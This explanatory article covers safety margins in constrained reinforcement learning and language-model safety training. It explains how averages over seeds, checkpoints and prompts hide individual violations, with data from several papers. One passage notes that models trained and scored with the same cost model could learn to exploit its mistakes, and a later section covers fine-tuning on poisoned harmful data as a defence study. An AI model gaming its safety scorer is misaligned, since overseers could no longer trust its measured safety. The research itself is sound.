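# Training to a tighter safety limit than the one required at deployment

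## Why would a safety limit in training differ from the one in deployment?

A safety limit in machine learning is a ceiling on some measure of unsafe behaviour, such as the number of accidents a simulated robot has per attempt or the average harm score of a chatbot's answers. Developers might set a lower ceiling during training than the model must meet in use, because training is partly random. Two runs of the same recipe produce models that differ in safety, so a recipe that meets the limit on average can still produce models that break it.

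For example, *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (Zabidi, Idris and Idris, 2026) describes tiny neural networks that decide whether a three-second clip contains a bird, so that a battery-powered recorder in a forest saves only the clips that do. A discarded clip can't be recovered, so the team set a minimum recall, the share of bird clips that a detector catches. The minimum was 98% for Micro, a network of 919 parameters, and 99% for the larger Edge.

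They trained each design five times and changed only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices (here the starting weights and the random distortions applied to training clips). The detector reports a bird when its estimated probability of one is above a decision threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed birds. They chose the highest threshold at which the mean recall over the five seeds still met the floor.

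| Detector | Floor | Mean recall | Recall of the five seeds | Seeds below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 98% | 98.30% | 97.88%, 98.32%, 98.24%, 98.44%, 98.64% | 1 |
| Edge | 99% | 99.01% | 99.24%, 99.12%, 98.84%, 98.80%, 99.04% | 2 |

These shortfalls are small. On a test set with 2,500 bird clips, the worst Micro detector missed 53 where the floor allows 50, and the worst Edge detector missed 30 where it allows 25. A different sample of clips could easily reverse either result. Still, a biologist who installed that Micro detector would have one that fell below the floor on the test set, even though the specification was met, because it applies to the mean over seeds.

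The obvious fix is to aim above the floor. Lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.30 raises Micro's mean recall to 99.2%, and the seeds then differ so little that all five must clear 98%. But precision, the share of reported clips that really contain a bird, falls from 84.7% to 79.7%. Zabidi and colleagues did something close to this for their smallest detector, Nano, which had no formal floor. They tuned the threshold until every seed cleared 97%, which gave a mean of 97.5% and so a safety margin of half a percentage point.

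### Cost, limit and margin

Research on safe training usually sets a ceiling on a *cost* instead of a floor on performance. A cost is a number that measures unsafe behaviour in one response or one episode (one attempt at a task, from start to finish). For the bird detectors, the cost is the miss rate, so Micro's 98% floor becomes a 2% ceiling.

The *deployment limit*, d, is the highest cost that the deployed model may have. The *training limit* is the number that the training algorithm enforces. It equals d − m, where m is the *margin*. A *run* is one complete training of a model, from start to final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). A *run-level violation* is a finished model whose own expected cost is above d. Micro's first seed appears to be one, with a miss rate of 2.12% on 2,500 clips. An *episode-level violation* is a single episode or response whose cost exceeds its threshold,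 whatever the model's average.

The bird team adjusted a threshold after training, but in most work on safe reinforcement learning the limit acts during training. The way it acts explains why finished models end up so near the limit.

### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error: the model acts, receives a reward, and the algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. The safe version adds a cost. Write π for the policy (the model's rule for choosing actions), J_R(π) for its expected reward per episode and J_C(π) for its expected cost. The problem is then:

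maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The second half is an *expected-cost constraint*. The commonest way to enforce it is to fold it into the objective with a weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, which is never negative:

J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on this combined score, then adjusts λ by the amount by which measured cost missed the limit, scaled by a step size α:

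new λ = max(0, λ + α · (measured mean cost − d))

Suppose the limit is 10 accidents per episode, λ is 0.50 and α is 0.02. If a batch of episodes averages 16 accidents, 6 over the limit, λ rises to 0.50 + 0.02 × 6 = 0.62. Behaviour that causes one more accident is then worth keeping only if it brings more than 0.62 of extra reward, up from 0.50. If the next batch averages 7 accidents, λ drops to 0.56. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

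A margin lowers the limit in this rule. With a training limit of 8, a batch that averages 9 accidents raises λ, even though 9 is acceptable in deployment. Much of the method's appeal is that nothing else in the algorithm has to change.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the same scheme to language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot on a score learned from people's preferences between answers. *Safe RLHF* splits that score in two, with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model trained on judgements of harm. A response counts as unsafe if its cost is positive and safe if its cost is negative. The researchers' stated goal was a cost of at most zero for every response, but reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee that, so they limited the mean cost instead and used a multiplier to enforce the limit.

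The paper's training settings include a margin, though it does not use that word. The limit on mean cost was 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe, in the first of three training rounds, and −3 in the second and third. In those later rounds, a model with a mean cost of −1 would be on the safe side of the boundary, but its multiplier would still rise. The stated purpose of the offset is to control the probability of harmful responses, so the margin was aimed at bad individual answers rather than differences between seeds. On the evaluation prompts, human labellers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. It is impossible to tell how much of that improvement came from the tighter limit, because the later rounds also added new preference data and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

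This formulation is still standard. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the same limit on mean cost and lists successors that replace it with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. These successors suggest that many researchers consider a limit on the mean too weak.

### Three averages that can hide a violation

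A model can meet its limit "on average" in at least three senses, because the average can be taken over repeated trials of one finished policy, over time within a training run, or across training runs. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates these three kinds of variation for reward, and the same division works for cost.

When a safety limit applies to the average over a model's responses, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model under a mean-cost limit of 0 and scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The version they judged best met the limit, with a mean cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses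 have a cost above zero. The bell curve is a guess, and the cost model makes mistakes, but no plausible distribution would make unsafe answers rare.

The right quantity to limit depends on the kind of harm. If harm adds up over many uses, as with minor wear on a machine, the limit should apply to the mean. If the concern is a single bad answer, the requirement should be a *chance constraint*, which caps the probability of exceeding a threshold.

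Averages over the checkpoints of one run hide something else. The multiplier reacts to cost that has already occurred, so cost tends to swing above and below the limit as training proceeds. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a broadly recognised challenge even for methods with a single multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make the theoretical side of the complaint: the Lagrangian approach guarantees compliance only on average over training iterations, and nobody can turn that into a compliant model by averaging the parameters of a large network. (Their own replacement, a fixed penalty, still limits only the expected cost.)

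A developer deploys one checkpoint, usually the last, and it may come from a point in training when unsafe behavior was at a peak. The average over checkpoints is the right measure only when training itself can do damage, as when a real robot learns on a factory floor and every accident counts.

The remaining average is the one over runs, which was the problem with the bird detectors. Research papers mostly compare algorithms, and a mean over seeds is reasonable for that. Claims of compliance often use the same kind of mean. For example, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six of its settings meet their mean-cost budgets. The mean can be within budget even when individual runs, and a great many individual episodes, are over it.

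The mean over runs can also matter in deployment if many different models are deployed together. If the five Micro detectors were spread evenly over a forest, the survey would miss 1.70% of bird clips, going by the test data, which is within the 2% limit. If every recorder used the first seed, the survey would miss 2.12%. Normally, though, a company trains one or more models and releases only one, so the safety its users can expect depends on that model alone, and safer runs that weren't released don't help them.

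Good behaviour on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others, so a smooth training curve does not establish that the final model is consistent. Chan and colleagues ran five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated control tasks. One of them, SAC, beat another, TD3, on every measure of reliability during training, but both did relatively poorly on tests of how consistently a finished policy performed.

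### Why half the runs may exceed the limit

A limit *binds* when the behaviour that earns the most reward would exceed it. This can happen with chatbots, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question can score well on helpfulness. When a limit binds, training is stable only when the mean cost equals the limit. If cost is above the limit, the multiplier λ rises and brings cost down, and if cost is below it, λ falls and the policy moves back towards higher reward and higher cost. If λ reaches 0, nothing restrains the policy, so cost climbs past the limit and λ starts to rise again.

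Any unused safety is wasted from the standpoint of reward. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their model that both met the limit of 0. One had a mean cost of −9.47 and a reward of 2.90, and the other had a mean cost of −0.58 and a reward of 4.26. They preferred the second, which was the right choice for the problem as posed. Dai and colleagues likewise count it as a strength that their multiplier shrinks once a model is safe enough, which avoids overdoing harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. The bird team applied the same idea by hand, with a rule of choosing the highest threshold that still meets the floor.

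The optimiser targets the limit itself, and real runs land around it. If the algorithm enforces a limit of d and the runs' final costs scatter symmetrically about it, about half the runs end above d. More stable training shrinks the typical excess, but about half the runs still violate the limit as long as the target is d. A team that trains five such models has a 1 in 32 chance that all five comply.

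If the deployment limit is d, training to a limit of d − m lowers the centre of the runs' results by m, so a run breaks the deployment limit only if its result is more than m above the training limit. The right m depends on how widely the results scatter, which is hard to estimate from a few runs.

Symmetry is an assumption that the mean alone cannot confirm. With a limit of 10, five runs with costs of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 14 average 10, and one run violates the limit by a wide margin. Costs of 11, 11, 11, 11 and 6 also average 10, but four runs violate the limit slightly. The argument also doesn't apply when the limit doesn't bind, because λ can then stay at zero and all the runs may finish well below d. The bird detectors fit the general pattern. Edge's mean cleared its floor by 0.01 points, and two of its five seeds fell below the floor. Micro's mean cleared its floor by 0.30 points, and one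 seed fell below. Five seeds are far too few to test the claim, and measured violation rates from safe reinforcement learning are better evidence.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has an older version of the same practice. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), notes that an item measured at its tolerance limit has up to a 50% chance of being wrongly accepted or rejected. It describes setting the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, with a "guard band" between the two. The guard band allows for error in measuring one object, whereas the margin in training has to cover real differences between models, which more precise measurement would not remove.

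## How often do safe RL runs break a limit they meet on average?

In the most detailed recent data, four of ten runs broke a limit that their training configurations met on average, though ten runs is a small sample. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars under a limit of 25 on the mean cost per episode. The ten runs came from three configurations that met this limit on average on one racing task when the researchers tested the finished policies.

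The researchers tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, could warn a car before it crashed. On the racing task it could not. This section uses the paper's appendix, which gives the cost of each run. The car drives on a walled track with 200 barriers, and contact with a barrier or a wall adds to its cost. Each figure below comes from 50 test episodes per run.

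| Configuration | Runs | Mean cost over runs | Runs within the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 10.73 | 2 |
| CPPOPID | 3 | 23.16 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with a CLIP reward | 5 | 22.06 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian combines the multiplier scheme described earlier with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It dates from Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark whose tasks later researchers adopted and extended. CPPOPID updates the multiplier with a different rule meant to reduce overshoot.

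Averaging over runs hides the violations here. The configuration with a mean far below the limit had no violations. The other two had means within 3 of the limit, and four of their eight runs exceeded it. We would expect half to exceed it if training targets the limit and runs scatter evenly around it, but eight runs are far too few to confirm this explanation.

Meeting the limit on average was unusual, and another 11 configurations trained under a cost constraint failed to do so. The task is a poor model of safe driving, because no car completed even the first stage of the route and much of the low cost came from the cars hardly moving.

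In the study's other two simulators, almost every run exceeded the limit on average. On MetaDrive, where the car shares the road with other traffic, only one of 36 runs met it. On Bullet Safety-Gym, where the agent must reach a goal without touching hazards, none of the 12 runs did. These simulators therefore provide little evidence about how often runs that meet the limit on average still break it.

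### A lower mean with more violations

Tetteh and Fleming trained the CLIP configuration twice on the racing task, with the same settings and five seeds. Each run lasted 50 epochs of 20,000 steps. The table gives the cost the software logged during training, first at the final epoch and then averaged over the last ten epochs.

| Seed | Final epoch, first set | Final epoch, second set | Last ten epochs, first set | Last ten epochs, second set |
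|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.75 | 21.37 | 16.14 | 21.57 |
| 123 | 36.37 | 28.16 | 22.39 | 21.58 |
| 456 | 21.70 | 13.61 | 32.63 | 12.13 |
| 789 | 23.07 | 27.00 | 24.11 | 21.45 |
| 1024 | 13.26 | 10.51 | 17.43 | 12.65 |
| Mean | 22.43 | 20.13 | 22.54 | 17.88 |
| Within 25 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the final epoch, the second set has a lower mean than the first (20.13 against 22.43), but two of its runs exceed the limit, compared with one in the first set. The second set's mean is low because seeds 456 and 1024 finished at about half the limit, which more than offsets the excess from seeds 123 and 789.

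Which set of runs is safer depends on whether the size of a breach matters. If any breach makes a model unusable, the first set is safer, with one unusable model in five runs compared with two in the second. If harm grows with the size of the breach, the second set looks better. Its two violations are 3.16 and 2.00 over the limit, while the first set's single violation is 11.37 over. Averaged over all five runs in each set, the excess is about 1.0 in the second and 2.3 in the first. The mean cost can't settle this choice, because runs below the limit offset runs above it.

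The columns for the last ten epochs show that averaging over checkpoints can also hide violations. In the first set, seed 123 averaged 22.39 over its last ten epochs, which is within the limit, but ended above it at 36.37. Seed 456 was over the limit on average but ended within it. Four of the five runs therefore comply whether measured by the ten-epoch average or the final epoch, but the run that fails is different. In the second set, all five runs comply on average over the last ten epochs, but two finish above the limit.

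### The same seed can give a different model

Repeating a run with the same seed and settings did not reproduce the same model in these experiments, though in principle it should. No seed in the table gave the same cost twice. Tetteh and Fleming compared five pairs of identically configured runs on an easier version of the track. Reward differed by as much as 47% within a pair, and in four of the five pairs one run's cost was more than double the other's in at least one epoch. A developer who finds a safe run therefore has to keep that checkpoint, because rerunning the seed may not reproduce it.

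A similar comparison on MetaDrive indicates roughly how far chance alone can move a published safety figure. The researchers meant to test a change to the method, but it never took effect, so they got a second set of runs under the original configuration. They defined a catastrophe as an episode with a cost above 100, four times the limit.

| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophes, first set | Catastrophes, second set | Difference |
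|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 runs) | 25.2% (5 runs) | 7.5 points |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 runs) | 21.2% (5 runs) | 6.8 points |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 runs) | 27.6% (5 runs) | 8.2 points |

Each percentage pools the episodes from all the runs in its set. The individual runs differed much more than these percentages do. On the hard setting, one run had no catastrophes in its 50 test episodes, and another had them in 48% of its episodes.

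Statistical tests found all three differences compatible with chance, as expected for two sets of runs that differ only by chance. Such differences are a reason to distrust small improvements. The paper's main positive result is that the CLIP reward cut catastrophes on the hard setting from 31.6% to 19.4%, a drop of 12.2 points. The interval around that difference, calculated from ten runs per method, excludes zero. But chance alone produced a gap two-thirds as large, and Tetteh and Fleming treat the direction of the effect as detectable and its size as imprecise.

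### Some of the scatter is measurement error

A test on a small number of episodes can make a run that meets the limit appear to break it, or the reverse. Tetteh and Fleming's racing results illustrate this well because they tested the CLIP policies more than once.

On the first 20 test episodes, the five runs had mean costs of 26.95, 53.30, 26.25, 9.90 and 8.30. Their average was 24.94, just inside the limit, even though three of the five runs exceeded it. The number of runs over the limit varied between tests. When the researchers extended the test to 50 episodes, two runs were over. In a separate test of 50 other episodes, only one was over, at 25.70, and the run that had averaged 53.30 on the first 20 episodes averaged 13.82.

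The costs vary this much because they depend heavily on a few bad episodes. In the 20-episode test, 82% of episodes had a cost of 25 or less and 8% had a cost above 100. One episode with a cost of 500 adds 25 to a 20-episode mean, which is the entire limit.

So the figure of four in ten reflects both real differences between trained models and luck in the choice of test episodes. Fifty episodes per run are too few to separate the two precisely. A team that wants to know whether its runs really differ should start by testing each one on more episodes, which would reduce the effect of luck and leave the real differences.

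### Runs that succeed or fail completely

In some experiments, each run either learns to be safe or does not learn it at all, rather than ending up slightly above or below the limit.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested several algorithms on a simulated vehicle that follows a winding path. The path swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the lane ends at 1.8 metres, so a vehicle that follows the path exactly will leave the lane. An episode counts as safe only if the vehicle stays in the lane throughout. Each algorithm had ten runs of 1,000 test episodes each. With SAC-Lagrangian, another multiplier method, 30.0% of the 10,000 episodes were safe.

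The paper also reports an interquartile mean of 16.7% over runs. This is the average after dropping the best and worst quarters, which with ten runs usually means dropping two from each end. If three runs were safe in every episode and seven were safe in none, the pooled rate would be 30%. Dropping two runs from each end would leave one perfect run out of six, or 16.7%. Both figures match, so the real runs were probably close to this pattern.

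In the paper's second task, a drone flies a loop under a 3-metre ceiling. CPO, an algorithm that limits expected cost without a multiplier, was safe in 70.0% of episodes, and the interquartile mean of its safety rate across runs was 83.3%. Ten runs would give exactly those two numbers if seven were safe in every episode and three were safe in none.

Yun and colleagues also report the safety rate of each method's worst run, which is the most useful figure for a developer who will train and release one model. If these reconstructions are right, the worst run is at or near 0% in both cases, which no one would expect from the 30% and 70% figures.

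Both algorithms exceeded the limit of zero on average across their runs, so strictly these runs do not belong in the count of limits met on average. They still matter because they show how badly an average can describe individual runs.

The standard deviation can give this pattern away. If each run's violation rate lies between 0 and 1, and the mean over runs is p, then the standard deviation can be at most:

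√(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation reaches that value only when every run has a violation rate of 0 or 1. In the drone example the mean violation rate is 30%, so an all-or-nothing split has a standard deviation of about 46%. No run would be near 30%, but someone reading "30% ± 46%" in a paper could think that runs typically violate the limit about 30% of the time. When the spread of violation rates is larger than the mean, there are usually a few very bad runs and a majority of fairly good ones. A slightly tighter limit is unlikely to fix the bad ones.

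Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone. They compared their method, which overrides unsafe actions as they arise, with a Lagrangian method trained on the same safety condition. The Lagrangian controllers had hard safety violations of up to 35%, even at the best checkpoint. The comparison used three seeds. Without the spread across them, a reader can't tell whether a figure of 35% comes from three runs that each fail about a third of the time, or from one that fails constantly and two that almost never do. The training method would need a general improvement in the first case, but discarding the bad run might be enough in the second.

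The figure is also harder to interpret because Haroon and colleagues select the checkpoints with the highest average reward per step, and these may not be the safest.

### Three seeds can agree by accident

Most of the counts so far rest on two to ten runs, because training is slow. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that runs entirely on graphics processors and is up to 200 times faster than comparable older ones. The speed let them train eight algorithms 20 times each on eight tasks, or 1,280 runs, and study how many random seeds a reliable comparison needs.

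Half the width of the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score fell from about 90% of that mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds helped less. These figures are averages across tasks, which differed widely. With ten seeds, the figure was about 5% on the two easiest navigation tasks and about 30% on the three hardest. The percentages combine reward and cost, so they do not measure variation in safety alone, but they give an idea of how little three runs can establish.

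On two tasks, Reacher Reach (a robot arm) and Point Push (a robot that pushes a block), the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more. A misleadingly narrow interval is worse than a wide one because it gives a team no sign that it needs more runs.

The same accident could make a safety margin too small. A team that sets its margin from the spread of three runs will sometimes see almost no spread by chance and conclude that it needs almost no margin.

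### Violations on the way to a safe model

A table of final results leaves out earlier checkpoints, so the average over checkpoints has to be measured separately. In CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, a simulated human has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four safe algorithms as they trained on this task. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training.

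On two other tasks, no algorithm exceeded the limit at any point, and even PPO with no safety constraint finished within it. Compliance on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can enforce a limit.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, propose *violation frequency*, which measures how often a run breaks its constraint during training. They are concerned that the multiplier reacts late to cost. CRAX instead measures severity with *cumulative violation*, which is the average excess over the limit across all of training, divided by the limit. Cost below the limit counts as zero excess, so a safe period cannot cancel a dangerous one.

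The two measures can rank runs in opposite orders. Take a limit of 25 and two imaginary runs with ten checkpoints each:

| | Costs at the ten checkpoints | Mean cost | Violation frequency | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Five at 26, five at 20 | 23 | 50% | 2% |
| Run B | One at 60, nine at 20 | 24 | 10% | 14% |

Both runs meet the limit on average, even though Run A often exceeds it by a trivial amount and Run B exceeds it once by a large amount. Run B is probably more worrying for a robot that learns in a real building.

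In the CRAX results, P3O, which adds a growing penalty for exceeding the safety limit, learned fastest on average of the four algorithms and had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess over the limit was larger than the limit itself.

Neither measure reveals whether the final model is safe, since Run B's bad checkpoint could be its first or its last.

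### How reporting conventions hide violations

Few of the usual summary statistics preserve the number of runs that met the limit.

A percentage pooled over all runs doesn't show whether failures were spread evenly across the runs or concentrated in a few. In Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping task, a method that switches to a recovery controller when it predicts danger was safe in 97.8% of episodes. The interval for the average run was narrow, at 97.5% to 98.2%, so every run probably failed in around 2% of episodes, and choosing more carefully among those runs would help little. It would help much more with SAC-Lagrangian, whose 30.0% seems to have come from a few excellent runs and many useless ones. Only a pooled rate of 100% shows that every run was safe in every episode tested. The method that Yun and colleagues propose reached 100% on both tasks.

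Trimmed averages such as the interquartile mean keep extreme results from distorting a comparison, but those results may be the important ones for safety. CPO's interquartile mean in the lane-keeping task was 73.7%, better than its pooled rate of 64.2%. In its worst episode, the vehicle ended up 77 metres outside a lane that extends 1.8 metres to each side.

Readers who see a short error bar below the limit on a chart may well also conclude that the method is reliably safe. But a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and it shrinks as runs are added even if the runs remain just as scattered. Suppose that 100 runs have a mean cost of 22 and a standard deviation of 5, with a limit of 25. The 95% interval for the mean is about 21 to 23, which is within the limit. If the costs follow a bell curve, though, about 27 of the 100 runs exceed it.

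Summary tables can give even less detail about individual runs. CRAX reports the share of tasks on which each algorithm was safe, and PPO-Lagrangian scores 100% on the two harder levels. Each level has eight tasks, and the reported percentages are all rounded multiples of one eighth. Each task is therefore counted once, as safe or unsafe, for all ten runs together, so an algorithm could score 100% even if several individual runs exceeded the limit.

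Averaging over checkpoints can hide a policy that breaks the limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained with OmniSafe, a widely used software library, and each cost in their training results is a mean over the last 100 completed episodes. An epoch on the racing task contains 20 episodes, so the "final epoch" figure covers about five epochs, and the policy changes after each one. If cost is 20 for four epochs and jumps to 40 in the fifth, the logged value is 24, which is within the limit of 25. A longer window can also change whether a method meets the limit on average. CPO's mean cost on the racing task was within the limit at the final epoch (23.0) but above it over the last ten (26.5).

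The study also found a much larger discrepancy, unrelated to seeds, between training and test costs. On the hard MetaDrive setting, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was 40.9 in the training log and 149.8 when the researchers tested the finished policies. Some difference is expected, because the policy explores at random and faces random traffic during training, while the test has no random exploration and uses fixed traffic. But a team that judged compliance from its training curves would have underestimated the test cost by a factor of more than three.

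The figure of four in ten comes from one research team and one task that no policy solved, with 50 test episodes per run, so it is not a general rate for safe reinforcement learning. A better estimate would need many papers that report compliance for each run, which can't be recovered from a mean with an error bar. Any team that publishes a mean over ten seeds has already measured ten costs, and could easily add a column for how many were within the limit.

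## Does the same happen when language models are trained for safety?

The same happens when the safety limit applies to an average over prompts. Language models can meet a limit on mean cost and still give unsafe answers to a tenth or even a quarter of prompts. There is less evidence on differences between runs. In the most relevant experiment, each model was trained three times, but only the mean and spread of the harm rates were published.

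### How safe answers offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "safety compensation". Its example has two prompts and a limit of 0 on mean cost. The model's answer to one prompt is very safe, with a cost of −10, and its answer to the other is unsafe, with a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one of its two answers is unsafe.

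The multiplier λ then falls while the unsafe answer is still there, which makes the problem worse. With a step size of 0.02, a λ of 0.50 drops to 0.45. Peng and colleagues showed the effect with a model that gave unsafe answers nearly half the time even though its mean cost was already below 0. Further training under a limit on mean cost did not make it safer.

Since a cost can be very negative, a limit on the mean cost does not effectively cap the number of unsafe answers. If 99 answers out of 100 have a cost of 1 and the last has a cost of −100, the mean is −0.01 and the model complies with the limit.

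### Penalising each unsafe answer

The remedy in the same paper, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces every cost C with max(C, 0) before taking the average. A safe answer counts as 0 however safe it is, so it can't offset anything. The two answers in the example now count as 0 and 5, with a mean of 2.5. The algorithm maximises

mean of [R − λ · max(C, 0)]

where R is the reward for helpfulness, minus a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The weight λ follows a new rule:

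new λ = min(λ + α · mean of max(C, 0), λ_max)

The same λ of 0.50 now rises to 0.55. It cannot fall, and it stops rising only when every answer in the batch is safe or when it reaches the cap λ_max. The algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers, then trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times cost.

Training does not push an answer with a cost of −0.1 to be any safer, so answers could cluster just below the boundary of 0. A developer could add a margin m by penalising every cost above −m instead of every cost above 0, but Peng and colleagues did not try this.

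The experiments used two models, Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Safe RLHF and SACPO both limit the mean cost. The table lists the results from highest mean cost to lowest.

| Model | Method | Mean cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Starting model | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Alpaca | Starting model | 6.24 | 44.0% |
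| Llama | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| Llama | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Alpaca | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% |
| Llama | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |
| Alpaca | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has a mean cost almost 7 below the boundary, but 23% of its answers are still unsafe. RePO gives the highest share of safe answers for both models and slightly raises the helpfulness score, whereas Safe RLHF lowers it.

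It is less clear how much of this is due to the penalty on individual answers. Throughout the table, the share of safe answers closely follows the mean cost, whatever the method. For example, RePO on Llama and Safe RLHF on Alpaca have almost the same mean cost and share of safe answers. RePO may therefore have worked mainly by making the models safer overall. A better test would compare the two penalties on one model at the same mean cost.

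A lower mean cost goes with fewer unsafe answers, which is mildly encouraging for anyone considering a margin, but the margin would have to be very large. If we interpolate between the rows, a model with a mean cost of exactly 0 would give safe answers to roughly 60% of prompts, and reaching 95% would take a mean near −13.5. These are rough figures that mix two models and three methods.

These results also depend on the cost model, which the researchers used for both training and scoring, so the language models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. GPT-4, judging answers to mostly different prompts, rated only 72.0% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers and 68.6% of the RePO-trained Llama's as safe. With Safe RLHF, the figures were 51.2% for Alpaca and 45.9% for Llama.

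### Limiting the share of bad cases

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) deals with a different stage of training, when a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model for some other task. This can undo part of the safety training. The paper's cost is the *degradation* on a prompt with a known safe answer, which is how much fine-tuning has lowered the log probability that the model gives that answer.

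They prove that a limit on mean degradation allows a fixed share of bad cases. In the proof, μ is the limit on the mean and τ is the largest acceptable degradation on any one prompt. If α × τ is less than μ, a share α of prompts can degrade by slightly more than τ while the mean stays within μ, as long as the other prompts don't degrade at all. For example, if μ is 1 and τ is 10, 5% of prompts could degrade by 12 and the rest by 0, and the mean would be 0.6.

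The proof assumes that degradation is never negative. Under that assumption, Markov's inequality caps the share of prompts with degradation at or above τ at μ/τ, which is 10% in the example. Lowering the limit on the mean from 1 to 0.5 would halve the cap to 5%. In Safe RLHF, costs can be negative, so a margin on the mean gives no such guarantee about individual cases.

Entesari and Fazlyab instead use a chance constraint: the share of safety examples that degrade by more than τ must be at most α. Their main experiments set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%. The difficulty is that each example counts as either 0 or 1, so a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and gives training no direction to follow. They therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it:

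max(1 + β · (Δ − τ), 0)

Here Δ is the degradation and β sets the steepness of the ramp. If the ramp's average is at most α, the share of violations is also at most α.

With the settings β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the constraint requires the mean of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005. This is very close to RePO's rectified cost, since examples that improve cannot offset examples that get worse. The approximation also has a built-in margin, because it is much stricter than the 5% target. If every example degraded by 0.05, none would exceed the threshold of 0.1, but the ramp would average 0.5, ten times what the constraint allows.

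Before each update, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning step would raise the ramp average too quickly, rather than waiting for a violation and then raising a multiplier. If the step would do so, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that avoids this, and otherwise it leaves the step alone.

The experiments used three models and three tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, sorting news stories by topic, and solving school maths problems. Each fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. The harm rate is the share of 700 other harmful prompts for which a classifier put the probability of a harmful answer above 0.4. The table gives the mean over three seeds, with the standard deviation for the new method.

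| Model | Task | Harm before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Sentiment | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% ± 3.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Maths | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% ± 5.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Sentiment | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% ± 2.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% ± 2.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Maths | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% ± 2.7 |
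| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% ± 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% ± 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% ± 3.2 |

The method kept harm close to its earlier level in every setting, 10 to 28 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. That is a good result given how heavily the data was poisoned, but the earlier level was already high, and a constraint on degradation does not reduce it. The protection also reduced performance on maths, where the smaller Qwen model solved 26.7% of problems, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

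### A buffer without a test

The algorithm can guarantee that the constraint holds throughout training only if it knows the ramp average exactly. In practice, it estimates the average from a batch of ten safety examples. One violation in the batch pushes the estimate to at least 10%, twice the permitted share, while a batch that happens to contain no violations can make a model that exceeds the limit appear to meet it.

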